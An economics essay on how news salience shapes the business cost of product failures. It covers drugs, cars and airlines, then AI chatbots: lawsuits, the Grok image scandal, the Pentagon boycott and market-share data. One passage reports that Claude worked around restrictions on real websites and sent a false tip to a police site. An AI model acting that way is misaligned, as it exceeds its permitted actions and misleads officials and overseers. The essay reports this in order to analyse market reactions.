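Customers can punish a firm only for failures they know about, and they learn of most failures from the news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many people died from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people that year. The three outlets made similar choices, so politics doesn't explain the pattern.

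Arnold Barnett counted front-page stories in the New York Times for a 1990 paper, and he and Alexander Wang restated the results in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Per death, air crashes received 60 times as much front-page coverage as AIDS, 1,500 times as much as car accidents and 6,000 times as much as cancer. An aircraft maker therefore has far more reason than a carmaker to fear publicity over a single death.

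The editors' choices are understandable. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's story would be the same as today's. But a firm's customers see the resulting coverage rather than the statistics.

### Why some failures get more attention

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names and judged whether it contained more men or more women. The smaller group always had the more famous names, and 80 of 99 people wrongly thought it was larger.

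Plane crashes are memorable in the same way. Road accidents kill nearly three times as many Americans every year as airline disasters killed in all of American aviation history up to 2000, according to *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, a chapter from a 2003 book by Roger Cobb and David Primo. Yet in a Gallup poll the chapter cites, the car was the most common choice for the safest way to travel.

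Paul Slovic, another psychologist, argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people also treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because the public understands trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause much more. Slovic's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island, killed nobody at the time but turned much of the public against nuclear power. His institute, Decision Research, applied the idea to firms in a set of slides, arguing that the stronger the signal, the more coverage an accident gets and the more it costs the company in the long run.

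A strong reaction to an accident can be sensible, for example when a crash exposes a design fault. But an accident can also seem ominous because it is strange or frightening, even when it reveals little about future risk.

Economists call an event's power to draw attention its salience. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010) built a model in which people overweight the outcomes that stand out most. Suppose a business is choosing between two programs. One costs $1,000 a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that would cost the business $50,000. The other costs $1,060 a year and never fails. Failures add an average of $50 a year to the cost of the first program, so it is still the better buy by $10.

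In the model, the buyer compares the two programs in each possible outcome. An outcome stands out if the gap between the two costs is large relative to their sum. (The full formula adds a small constant.) If nothing goes wrong, the costs are $1,000 and $1,060, and the salience is 60/2,060, or 0.03. If the cheaper program fails, the costs are $51,000 and $1,060, and the salience is 49,940/52,060, or 0.96. The buyer therefore concentrates on the failure and gives the other outcome less weight, multiplying it by a factor that Bordalo and colleagues set at about 0.7. The buyer then acts as if the chance of failure were

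0.001 / (0.001 + 0.7 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00143

At that chance, the risk seems to cost $71 a year, so the buyer pays an extra $60 to avoid it.

Now suppose the cheaper program never fails badly but wastes $50 a year through small errors. The buyer compares $1,050 with $1,060 and chooses the cheaper program. The average harm is the same in both cases, but the seller loses the customer only when the harm comes as a rare disaster.

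Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015) later argued that successful firms draw customers' attention to their best attribute, as Walmart does with its low prices. A firm with a good safety record may find this hard, because advertising safety also reminds customers of the danger. *The Inconvenient Public*, a work on product liability, warns that manufacturers may put their finances at risk by drawing attention to the hazards of their products. Airlines seldom advertise their low crash rates, though Volvo could sell cars on safety because drivers already knew that cars crash.

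### Do Friday warnings do less good?

The worst failures usually get the most coverage, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the publicity or to the harm. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) separated the two by using the day of the week on which the FDA issued 441 safety alerts about medicines between 1999 and 2016. People pay less attention to news at the end of the week, so an alert issued on a Friday should reach fewer doctors and patients than an equally serious one issued on a Tuesday.

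People shared Friday alerts 34 percent less on social media, and 23 to 66 percent fewer news articles mentioned them. Friday alerts were also 12 to 51 percent less likely to get any news coverage.

Diestre and colleagues searched the FDA's database of suspected side effects for reports that listed the drug as the main suspect. They compared the number of reports before each alert with the numbers one, three and six months after it. Reports should fall if the warning leads doctors to prescribe the drug less, and they fell less after Friday alerts. The researchers estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would cut drug-related side effects by 9 to 12 percent, serious complications by 6 to 15 percent and deaths by 22 to 36 percent. The gap between Friday alerts and other alerts narrowed over longer periods, as we would expect if news of a Friday alert spreads slowly but eventually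 reaches doctors.

The FDA did not choose the days at random, so other differences between the alerts could explain part of the result. Alerts about drugs from companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49 to 56 percent more likely to come out on a Friday, and those drugs may differ from others. The side-effect reports are also unverified, and publicity can prompt people to report side effects they would otherwise have ignored. That would make well-publicized alerts look less effective than they were, which would hide a Friday effect rather than create one. But the estimate for deaths is surprisingly large for a difference of a few days.

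*Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022) quotes Joseph Ross, a doctor at Yale, who accepted that the effect was real but thought it mattered much more that the FDA issued an alert at all. Medical records systems and professional guidelines eventually include the warning, whatever day it came out. The FDA said it issued alerts as soon as it had the information.

The study implies that how much business a drug company loses over a danger depends partly on the day of the week the alert is issued, since Friday alerts also reduced use of the drugs by less. Diestre and colleagues could not tell whether companies or the FDA knew this.

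### When coverage outran the fault

In August 2009, a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three relatives. One of them had called emergency services from the car, and broadcasters played the recording across the country. Investigators found that a floor mat of the wrong size had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled millions of cars over their floor mats, and in January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million over pedals that could stick. It also briefly stopped selling eight models in the United States.

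Many reports suggested a more frightening cause, a hidden fault in the cars' electronics. By mid-2010, the car safety regulator, NHTSA, had received complaints alleging 93 deaths in 75 crashes, but the San Diego crash was the only one it had traced to a fault in the car. It asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. In February 2011, after ten months of work, they reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases. Many of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal, as in the Audi scare of the 1980s. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness blamed its software.

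Toyota's American sales changed as follows:

| Period | Sales compared with a year earlier | Share of the US market |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −20% | 17.0% |
| January 2010 | −16% | 14.1% |
| February 2010 | −9% | 12.8% |
| March 2010 | +41% | 17.5% |
| 2010 | −0.4% | 15.2% |
| 2011 | −7% | 12.9% |
| 2012 | +27% | 14.4% |

Toyota won buyers back in March with interest-free loans and free maintenance, so its market share recovered faster than its profit on each car. If it had kept its 2009 share through 2010, it would have sold about 200,000 more cars, or roughly 10 percent of its expected sales. The scare probably did not cause all of that loss, because General Motors and Chrysler were recovering from bankruptcy and a government scheme to replace old cars had helped Toyota in 2009. The further fall in 2011 was mainly due to the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which disrupted Toyota's factories.

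Buyers therefore punished Toyota partly for a fault that investigators could not find. Toyota had, however, misled customers about the floor mats and pedals, which it admitted in 2014 when it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case. That admission came more than three years after the lost sales of 2010, so it can't have caused them.

### Which failure would a firm fix?

Suppose an invented firm's product can fail in two ways. A dramatic failure harms one person a year and costs the firm $500 million in business. A quiet failure harms a hundred people a year, but few customers hear about it, and it costs the firm $5 million. The firm could prevent either one for $20 million a year:

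| | Dramatic failure | Quiet failure |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each year | 1 | 100 |
| Business lost each year | $500 million | $5 million |
| Business lost per person harmed | $500 million | $50,000 |
| Firm's gain from preventing it | $480 million | −$15 million |

A profit-seeking firm prevents only the dramatic failure. If the public values preventing each injury at $1 million, it would prefer that the firm prevent only the quiet one, which would provide $100 million in benefits for $20 million. Preventing the dramatic failure would provide only $1 million in benefits. A fine of just over $150,000 for each quiet injury would make it worthwhile for the firm to prevent both.

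Publicity about the dramatic failure might lead the firm to neglect the quiet one even more. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on what the tests measure and less on creative thinking, which is hard to score. A strong reward for the measured task can therefore do more harm than no reward if both tasks compete for the same time.

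Suppose the firm has ten safety engineers who can each prevent ten little-publicized injuries a year. If publicity leads the firm to move all of them to the dramatic failure, they prevent one injury a year while a hundred others happen. The firm could avoid this by hiring more engineers, and some work, such as better testing, may reduce both kinds of failure. But it can't so easily get more of its managers' attention or more time before a launch.

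Regulators may also put speed ahead of quality when the public can easily count what they produce. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines later had significantly more serious side effects, including deaths. A likely explanation is that anyone can count a regulator's approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear.

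### Can overreaction make up for failures nobody notices?

Overreaction would be useful if firms escaped blame for most of the harm they did. In a 1968 paper on crime, the economist Gary Becker showed how a large penalty could make up for a small chance of being caught. For a firm to bear the full cost of its failures on average,

penalty = harm / chance of tracing the failure to the firm

If each failure does $10 million of harm and outsiders trace only one in fifty to the firm responsible, the right penalty for a traced failure is $500 million, which equals the harm from all fifty. That looks absurdly harsh when only one failure is in the news. A large penalty would be most useful where safety margins are hidden, because reputation alone protects those margins poorly.

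Publicity mostly goes to failures that people would notice anyway. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, so the penalty there hardly needs multiplying. A heart attack caused by a painkiller looks like any other, so drug makers are more likely to escape blame. Each of these deaths also gets little coverage. News coverage therefore tends to add the most to the penalty where Becker's formula would add the least.

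Publicity helps more when one report leads people to look for similar cases. In February 2000, a Houston television station reported several deadly crashes involving Firestone tyres. Viewers and lawyers then reported others. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and Firestone announced its recall in August.

### When customers choose something more dangerous

Barnett and Wang report that ticket sales for DC-10 flights fell by 36 percent in the two weeks after the 1989 Sioux City crash. Travellers who took another jet lost little, but any who drove instead took a greater risk. Barnett and Wang put the chance of dying on a flight with a major American airline at 1 in 6.5 million from 1987 to 1996, while a 1,000-mile drive carried a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 at the average American road-death rate of the time.

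The clearest evidence comes from the terrorist attacks of September 2001, after which many Americans drove instead of flying. In a 2009 paper, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that this shift may have caused as many as 2,300 road deaths. Fear was only one reason for it, since new airport security checks also made flying slower.

A warning about a medicine can have the same effect. In October 1995, British officials announced that newer contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots of older ones. The actual risk was around 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and around 25 on the newer ones, compared with about 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had about 13,000 more abortions in 1996 than in 1995. Some of that rise may have had other causes, but a woman who became pregnant because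 of the warning faced a higher risk of clots than the pill had posed.

### The reward for hiding a failure

The larger the reaction to a failure, the more a firm gains by keeping it out of the news. Suppose a firm would lose $500 million in business if it disclosed a failure. If it hid the failure, it would lose $1 billion if someone found out and nothing otherwise. Hiding pays on average if the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. If customers reacted more calmly to disclosure, so that it cost only $100 million while exposure still cost $1 billion, hiding would pay only if the chance was below 10 percent.

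Customers' overreaction therefore encourages firms both to prevent failures and to conceal them. Regulators can discourage concealment by punishing it more harshly than the failure itself, and California suspended Cruise partly because the company kept silent about its car dragging a pedestrian. But this threat is unlikely to deter a firm that expects one visible failure to ruin it, because that firm has nothing more to lose from a cover-up.

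### Which AI harms make the news?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to find the 16,312 articles that described negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one:

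| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Society, such as job losses and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Thinking and emotions, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content, such as sexual images or advice on weapons | 8.3% |
| Threats to human survival | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Few of these harms would send customers to a competitor. A quarter of all the articles discussed economic risks, such as AI replacing workers, which an employer may see as a reason to buy the product. Many articles also described what AI might do in future rather than what it had done. The study does not show how often the news covers ordinary malfunctions, because Allaham and colleagues left out categories that the model classified less reliably, including poor performance and interrupted service.

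Volunteers and editors collect reports for the AI Incident Database, mostly from the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the AI in 35 percent of them. Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, which use realistic fake images, video or audio, each accounted for more than 40 incidents.

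These counts are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, nearly all the reports are in English, and a few people submitted a large share of them. The number of articles about an incident is also an unreliable measure of publicity, because it depends partly on when a volunteer stopped searching. Nobody has a full count of AI harms to compare with the coverage, whereas Our World in Data had one for deaths.

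Publicity also fails to punish a developer if nobody knows whose product was involved, because customers can't tell which product to abandon. In 9 percent of the incidents, the reports identified neither the developer nor the user of the AI, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes. Yet these incidents made up 29 percent of those with a recorded response in the database. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and parents, police and politicians demanded action. Such stories can still lead to new laws.

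Companies seldom responded in public. Richards and colleagues judged that 97 percent of the reports the database's editors had labelled as responses did not meet the database's own definition, which requires an official statement from the organization responsible. The few official statements promised improvement without explaining what would change. A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, Microsoft published a blog post. When a Microsoft AI product harmed another organization in 2023, Microsoft began an investigation within a month. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an organization can complain more effectively than scattered users.

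Some failures go unnoticed until researchers look for them. Hundreds of American hospitals used an algorithm from the software company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its alerts with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor who received no alert had no reason to suspect the software, and patients would seldom have known that the hospital was using it.

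## Have AI developers lost customers over visible failures?

Chatbots ought to be easy to abandon after a failure, because most people use them for free and can install a rival in a minute. Several chatbot failures have made international news.

In this section, market share usually means a chatbot's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps on American phones. These estimates come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from a firm that tracks app use:

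| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | 13% | – | 12% |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February 2026 | 42% | 25% | 4% | 15.3% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 25% | 10% | 13.5% |

ChatGPT looks stronger on other measures. *ChatGPT's market share falls below 50% for the first time* (Mouhsine, 2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the world market in May 2026. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots that September. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once counts as one user of each, but as ten ChatGPT sessions and one Claude session.

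### Google's early mistakes

In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Bard could not lose users over the error, because Google did not open it to the public until March. Investors also had another reason to sell, because Microsoft had just presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and the error made Google appear to be behind.

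A year later, Bard's successor, Gemini, drew Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and it took about six months to bring the feature back. Google was not publishing Gemini's user numbers then, so outsiders can't tell how many people left in those weeks.

Any loss of Gemini users was temporary. Gemini's share of American app users rose from 14.7 percent in January 2025 to 25.2 percent a year later, according to Apptopia. In October 2026, Alphabet said that the app had passed a billion monthly users worldwide. But these failures were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and Google could promote Gemini through Android phones and its search engine. Gemini's recovery is therefore weak evidence of how users would respond to a chatbot that had hurt someone.

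### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users shortly before the first lawsuit and 800 million in October. By December it had nearly 900 million, according to Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. OpenAI also reported 7 million workplace subscriptions in November, 40 percent more than two months earlier. Governments responded more strongly than customers did. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots,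 and California passed a law requiring such chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users.

ChatGPT's market share fell from 57 percent in August to about 45 percent in January, but Google had released a very popular image tool, Nano Banana, on the day the Raines sued. Muppidi reports that Gemini's share of downloads rose again in late November, after Google released Gemini 3. Claude still had only about 1.5 percent of users in January, though it should have gained if people had been leaving ChatGPT over safety, since Anthropic was the developer best known for emphasizing it. Grok gained more than Claude, despite a scandal of its own.

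Users also couldn't judge ChatGPT's safety record from the lawsuits. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, so a handful of lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, or how it compares with its rivals.

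Some customers wanted the warm, agreeable manner that the plaintiffs blamed. Raine had used GPT-4o, which was known for that manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August, before the first lawsuit, so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

### Why Grok grew during its scandals

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can ask it questions publicly. In July 2025, after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and apologized.

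The company released a more capable model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. The data firm Appfigures estimated that the app's daily iPhone revenue roughly quadrupled within three days. Grok's share of American app users was 1.6 percent in January 2025, and Apptopia put it at 8 to 12 percent by late summer.

The American government still bought from xAI after the posts. Within a week of them, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wired reported that the agency that buys for civilian departments had dropped a planned deal for Grok because of the posts. The agency signed a deal in September, at 42 cents per department.

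Grok's next failure harmed far more people. Around the end of 2025, users found that it would undress people in photographs, including children, and post the results publicly. Masnick and Bode write that Musk first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, then warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". xAI restricted the feature in January, but The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the restrictions slowed but did not stop the flow of abusive images.

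Downloads of Grok surged just as the news broke, according to Kantrowitz (2026). Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) reports that Grok had 7 million downloads in January and was among the world's ten most downloaded iPhone apps for the first time. Its US market share rose from 12 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January. The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 14 to 17.8 percent.

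The publicity may even have advertised the feature. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that sexual content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Most of the people in the pictures were presumably not Grok's customers, so they could not switch to a competitor. The British financial firms that harmed third parties escaped a reputational penalty for the same reason.

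Grok's growth ended in the spring. Its share slipped to 13.5 percent in March, but more than half of that fall was a side effect of Claude's rise, which would have reduced Grok's share to 14.3 percent even if the other apps had kept their relative sizes. Grok then lost 28.2 percent of its American daily users between April and June, according to Apptopia, and most of those who left were casual users. People who objected to the images would probably have left in January or February, when Grok was still growing. Better rivals, fading novelty and the limits on images are likelier reasons. In August, a new model, Grok 4.6, brought the first monthly rise in downloads since January.

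Courts and regulators reacted more strongly than users. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The Jerusalem Post lists investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, and reports that Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries.

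SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, which OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links to Grok's images. Subscriptions to Grok and X together brought in about $365 million in 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *SpaceX*), so losing every subscriber for a year would have cost the company less than it may have to pay in court. More people sued in November 2026, alleging that Grok had made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

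An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026, so customers there no longer have the choice of using these apps.

### How long did the ChatGPT boycott last?

The sharpest measured shift in chatbot users followed a dispute over a military contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal was worth up to $200 million.

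OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same main limits that Anthropic had wanted. He later admitted it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

The next day, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Downloads of Claude rose 51 percent that day, and it topped Apple's American App Store. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

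A percentage rise in deletions can mislead if the usual rate isn't given. If one user in a thousand normally deletes an app each day, a 295 percent rise means that about four in a thousand do. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday, but that left them only 2 percent below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's worldwide audience on phones was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

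The rush to delete ChatGPT had mostly passed by April. Futurism reports that uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that ChatGPT also had 78 percent more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were only about 30 percent higher that month. Some of that increase may have come from better rivals rather than the boycott.

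It is hard to see an effect of the boycott in ChatGPT's market share. The share fell by 3.3 percentage points in March, the same amount as in February, and the Pentagon deal came only at the end of February. In June, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

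Claude's gains lasted longer. Its share rose from about 4 percent in February to 10 percent in March and roughly 17 percent in May. By August it had fallen to 14.4 percent, partly because Apptopia had added Meta AI to its comparison. But Claude's daily users had also fallen 12.4 percent from their June peak, and downloads were 57 percent below their March high.

The dispute probably caused much of that weekend's surge in Claude downloads, since downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose only 9 percent while Claude's jumped by 37 and 51 percent. Apptopia credited Claude's rise mainly to better products and advertising, which better explain why people were still joining in May. Claude was already growing before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store in late January and entered the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI for putting advertising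 in ChatGPT.

Few of Claude's new users seem to have given up ChatGPT. By May, Claude had about 12 times as many American daily users as at the start of the year, and ChatGPT had 12 percent fewer. Given their January shares, Claude gained roughly three times as many users as ChatGPT lost. Apptopia found that 65.8 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3 percent in January. But ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

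### Why the boycott was not a test of safety

Neither company's safety record changed during the dispute, and ChatGPT became no more likely to harm its users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but his argument applied to Claude as much as to ChatGPT. Many users objected to OpenAI's politics. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, some also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. The boycott resembles Tesla's loss of buyers over Musk's politics more than any customer reaction to a crash.

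The boycott over the Pentagon dispute shows that chatbot users can leave quickly when they want to, so the effort of switching can't be the main reason why no similar boycott followed the suicide lawsuits. One possible reason is that most adults who read about a suicidal teenager do not think ChatGPT endangers them. Another is that the Pentagon dispute gave users one company to leave and another to join. The lawsuits offered no such contrast between companies, since families had also sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over suicides.

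The one customer that certainly left during the dispute was the US government, and it left the company that insisted on stricter limits.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and staff use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

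Investors were not put off. On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, fell below $83 within a week, and were about 45 percent above that price on 4 December. The shares might have sold for more without the report, but an event study cannot test that because Anthropic had no public share price on 9 October.

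It is also too early to judge from sales. The first quarter to include the report ends on 31 December, and the Apptopia figures above stop in August, when Claude's app was already losing users. Business customers may not have seen much reason to leave, since the incidents happened during Anthropic's own work rather than theirs and Anthropic disclosed them itself. The Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October, but its investigation had begun in the summer.

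Pooling many failures would measure investors' reactions more reliably than studying one company's shares. If each share price varies as much as the average American one did in Kothari and Warner's data, an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies can detect an average one-day loss of about 1 percent. For the least volatile shares, it can detect a loss of about a quarter of a percent. But such a sample would exclude OpenAI, and Anthropic before November 2026. At companies as large as Alphabet and Microsoft, a chatbot could also lose many of its users without moving the share price by 1 percent.

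### What buyers say they want

Business buyers tell researchers that they care about safety, but the most widely quoted surveys come from investors in AI companies. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024. Security and safety were cited by 46 percent as a reason for switching models, price by 44 percent and performance by 42 percent, which are too close to rank. In a smaller Menlo survey in 2025, only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

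Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy when choosing a model. The firm is an investor in OpenAI and profits if buyers favour companies it partly owns. Security, to a business, also mostly means keeping its own data confidential. A bank can care a great deal about confidentiality and still disregard what a chatbot said to a teenager when choosing a model.

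Consumers often use AI that they do not trust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66 percent of people used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In a Gallup poll that year, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. A person can consistently hold that view and use ChatGPT every day, because one person quitting a chatbot would change almost nothing, whereas a new law would bind every developer.

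Experiments suggest that people overreact to errors they see for themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people bet money on forecasts by either a person or an algorithm. People who had watched the algorithm make its forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. If chatbot users behave the same way, a wrong answer in their own work may be more likely to drive them away than reading about a death linked to a chatbot.

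In a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices, so researchers can calculate how much they value each feature. Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert ran one in 2022 and found that consumers would pay extra for AI that could explain its decisions, but not for AI that was better for the environment. The pattern is similar to Grok's, in that people would pay for a benefit to themselves but not for one that mostly goes to others. But the experiment did not measure what people would pay for a lower risk of serious harm.

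### Do customers simply follow the best model?

Market shares have tracked new products more closely than failures. Gemini gained after Nano Banana and Gemini 3, and Grok after Grok 4 and Grok 4.6. OpenAI seems to have seen its position the same way. In December 2025, while several suicide lawsuits were pending, Altman declared an eight-week "code red" because of competition and told employees to concentrate on the company's core products (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

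Quality explains business customers' choices better than a reputation for safety does, because businesses can test models on their own work. Nolan cites Menlo Ventures' estimate that before the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Claude had almost no share of the consumer market at that time. Anthropic's reputation for safety was the same in both markets, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Claude's strength in writing code can account for it, because businesses pay for that and most consumers do not need it.

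Price also matters. Axios cites data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose which company's model handles each request. The most used model there in February 2026 came from MiniMax, a Chinese company known for low prices. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and many large businesses buy directly from developers.

Habit and distribution may influence consumers more than quality does. Apptopia found that 86 percent of Americans who regularly use chatbot apps use only one, and suggested that most people do not notice much difference between the models. In August 2026, it found that Meta AI had overtaken Gemini on American phones. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84 percent of its American daily users between March and July, a far steeper fall than Grok's, even though Copilot had no comparable scandal.

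Some users could still have left over safety while the total grew rapidly. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had left because of the first suicide lawsuit, OpenAI would have lost 14 million people. Its weekly total could still have risen to 800 million by October if 114 million others had joined.

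## How do visible failures change what AI developers do?

An AI developer that has lost few customers over past failures may still worry about the next one. Anthropic had to describe such worries in its *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before it could sell shares to the American public. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the prospectus's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

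Anthropic says in the prospectus that a safety lapse could hurt it disproportionately because it sells to businesses. It also told investors that it could suffer from other developers' mistakes, since an incident "involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

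Companies list risks partly to keep shareholders from later suing them for leaving something out, so Anthropic's list shows what could happen rather than what the company thinks is likely. Most of CrowdStrike's business customers stayed after a failure that stopped their computers. Anthropic's customers could leave more easily, since many already use several developers' models. Anthropic also depends on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue.

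### What a delay costs

Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions could slow it down relative to its rivals. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, so these models earned more than $13.6 billion, or about $4.5 billion a month.

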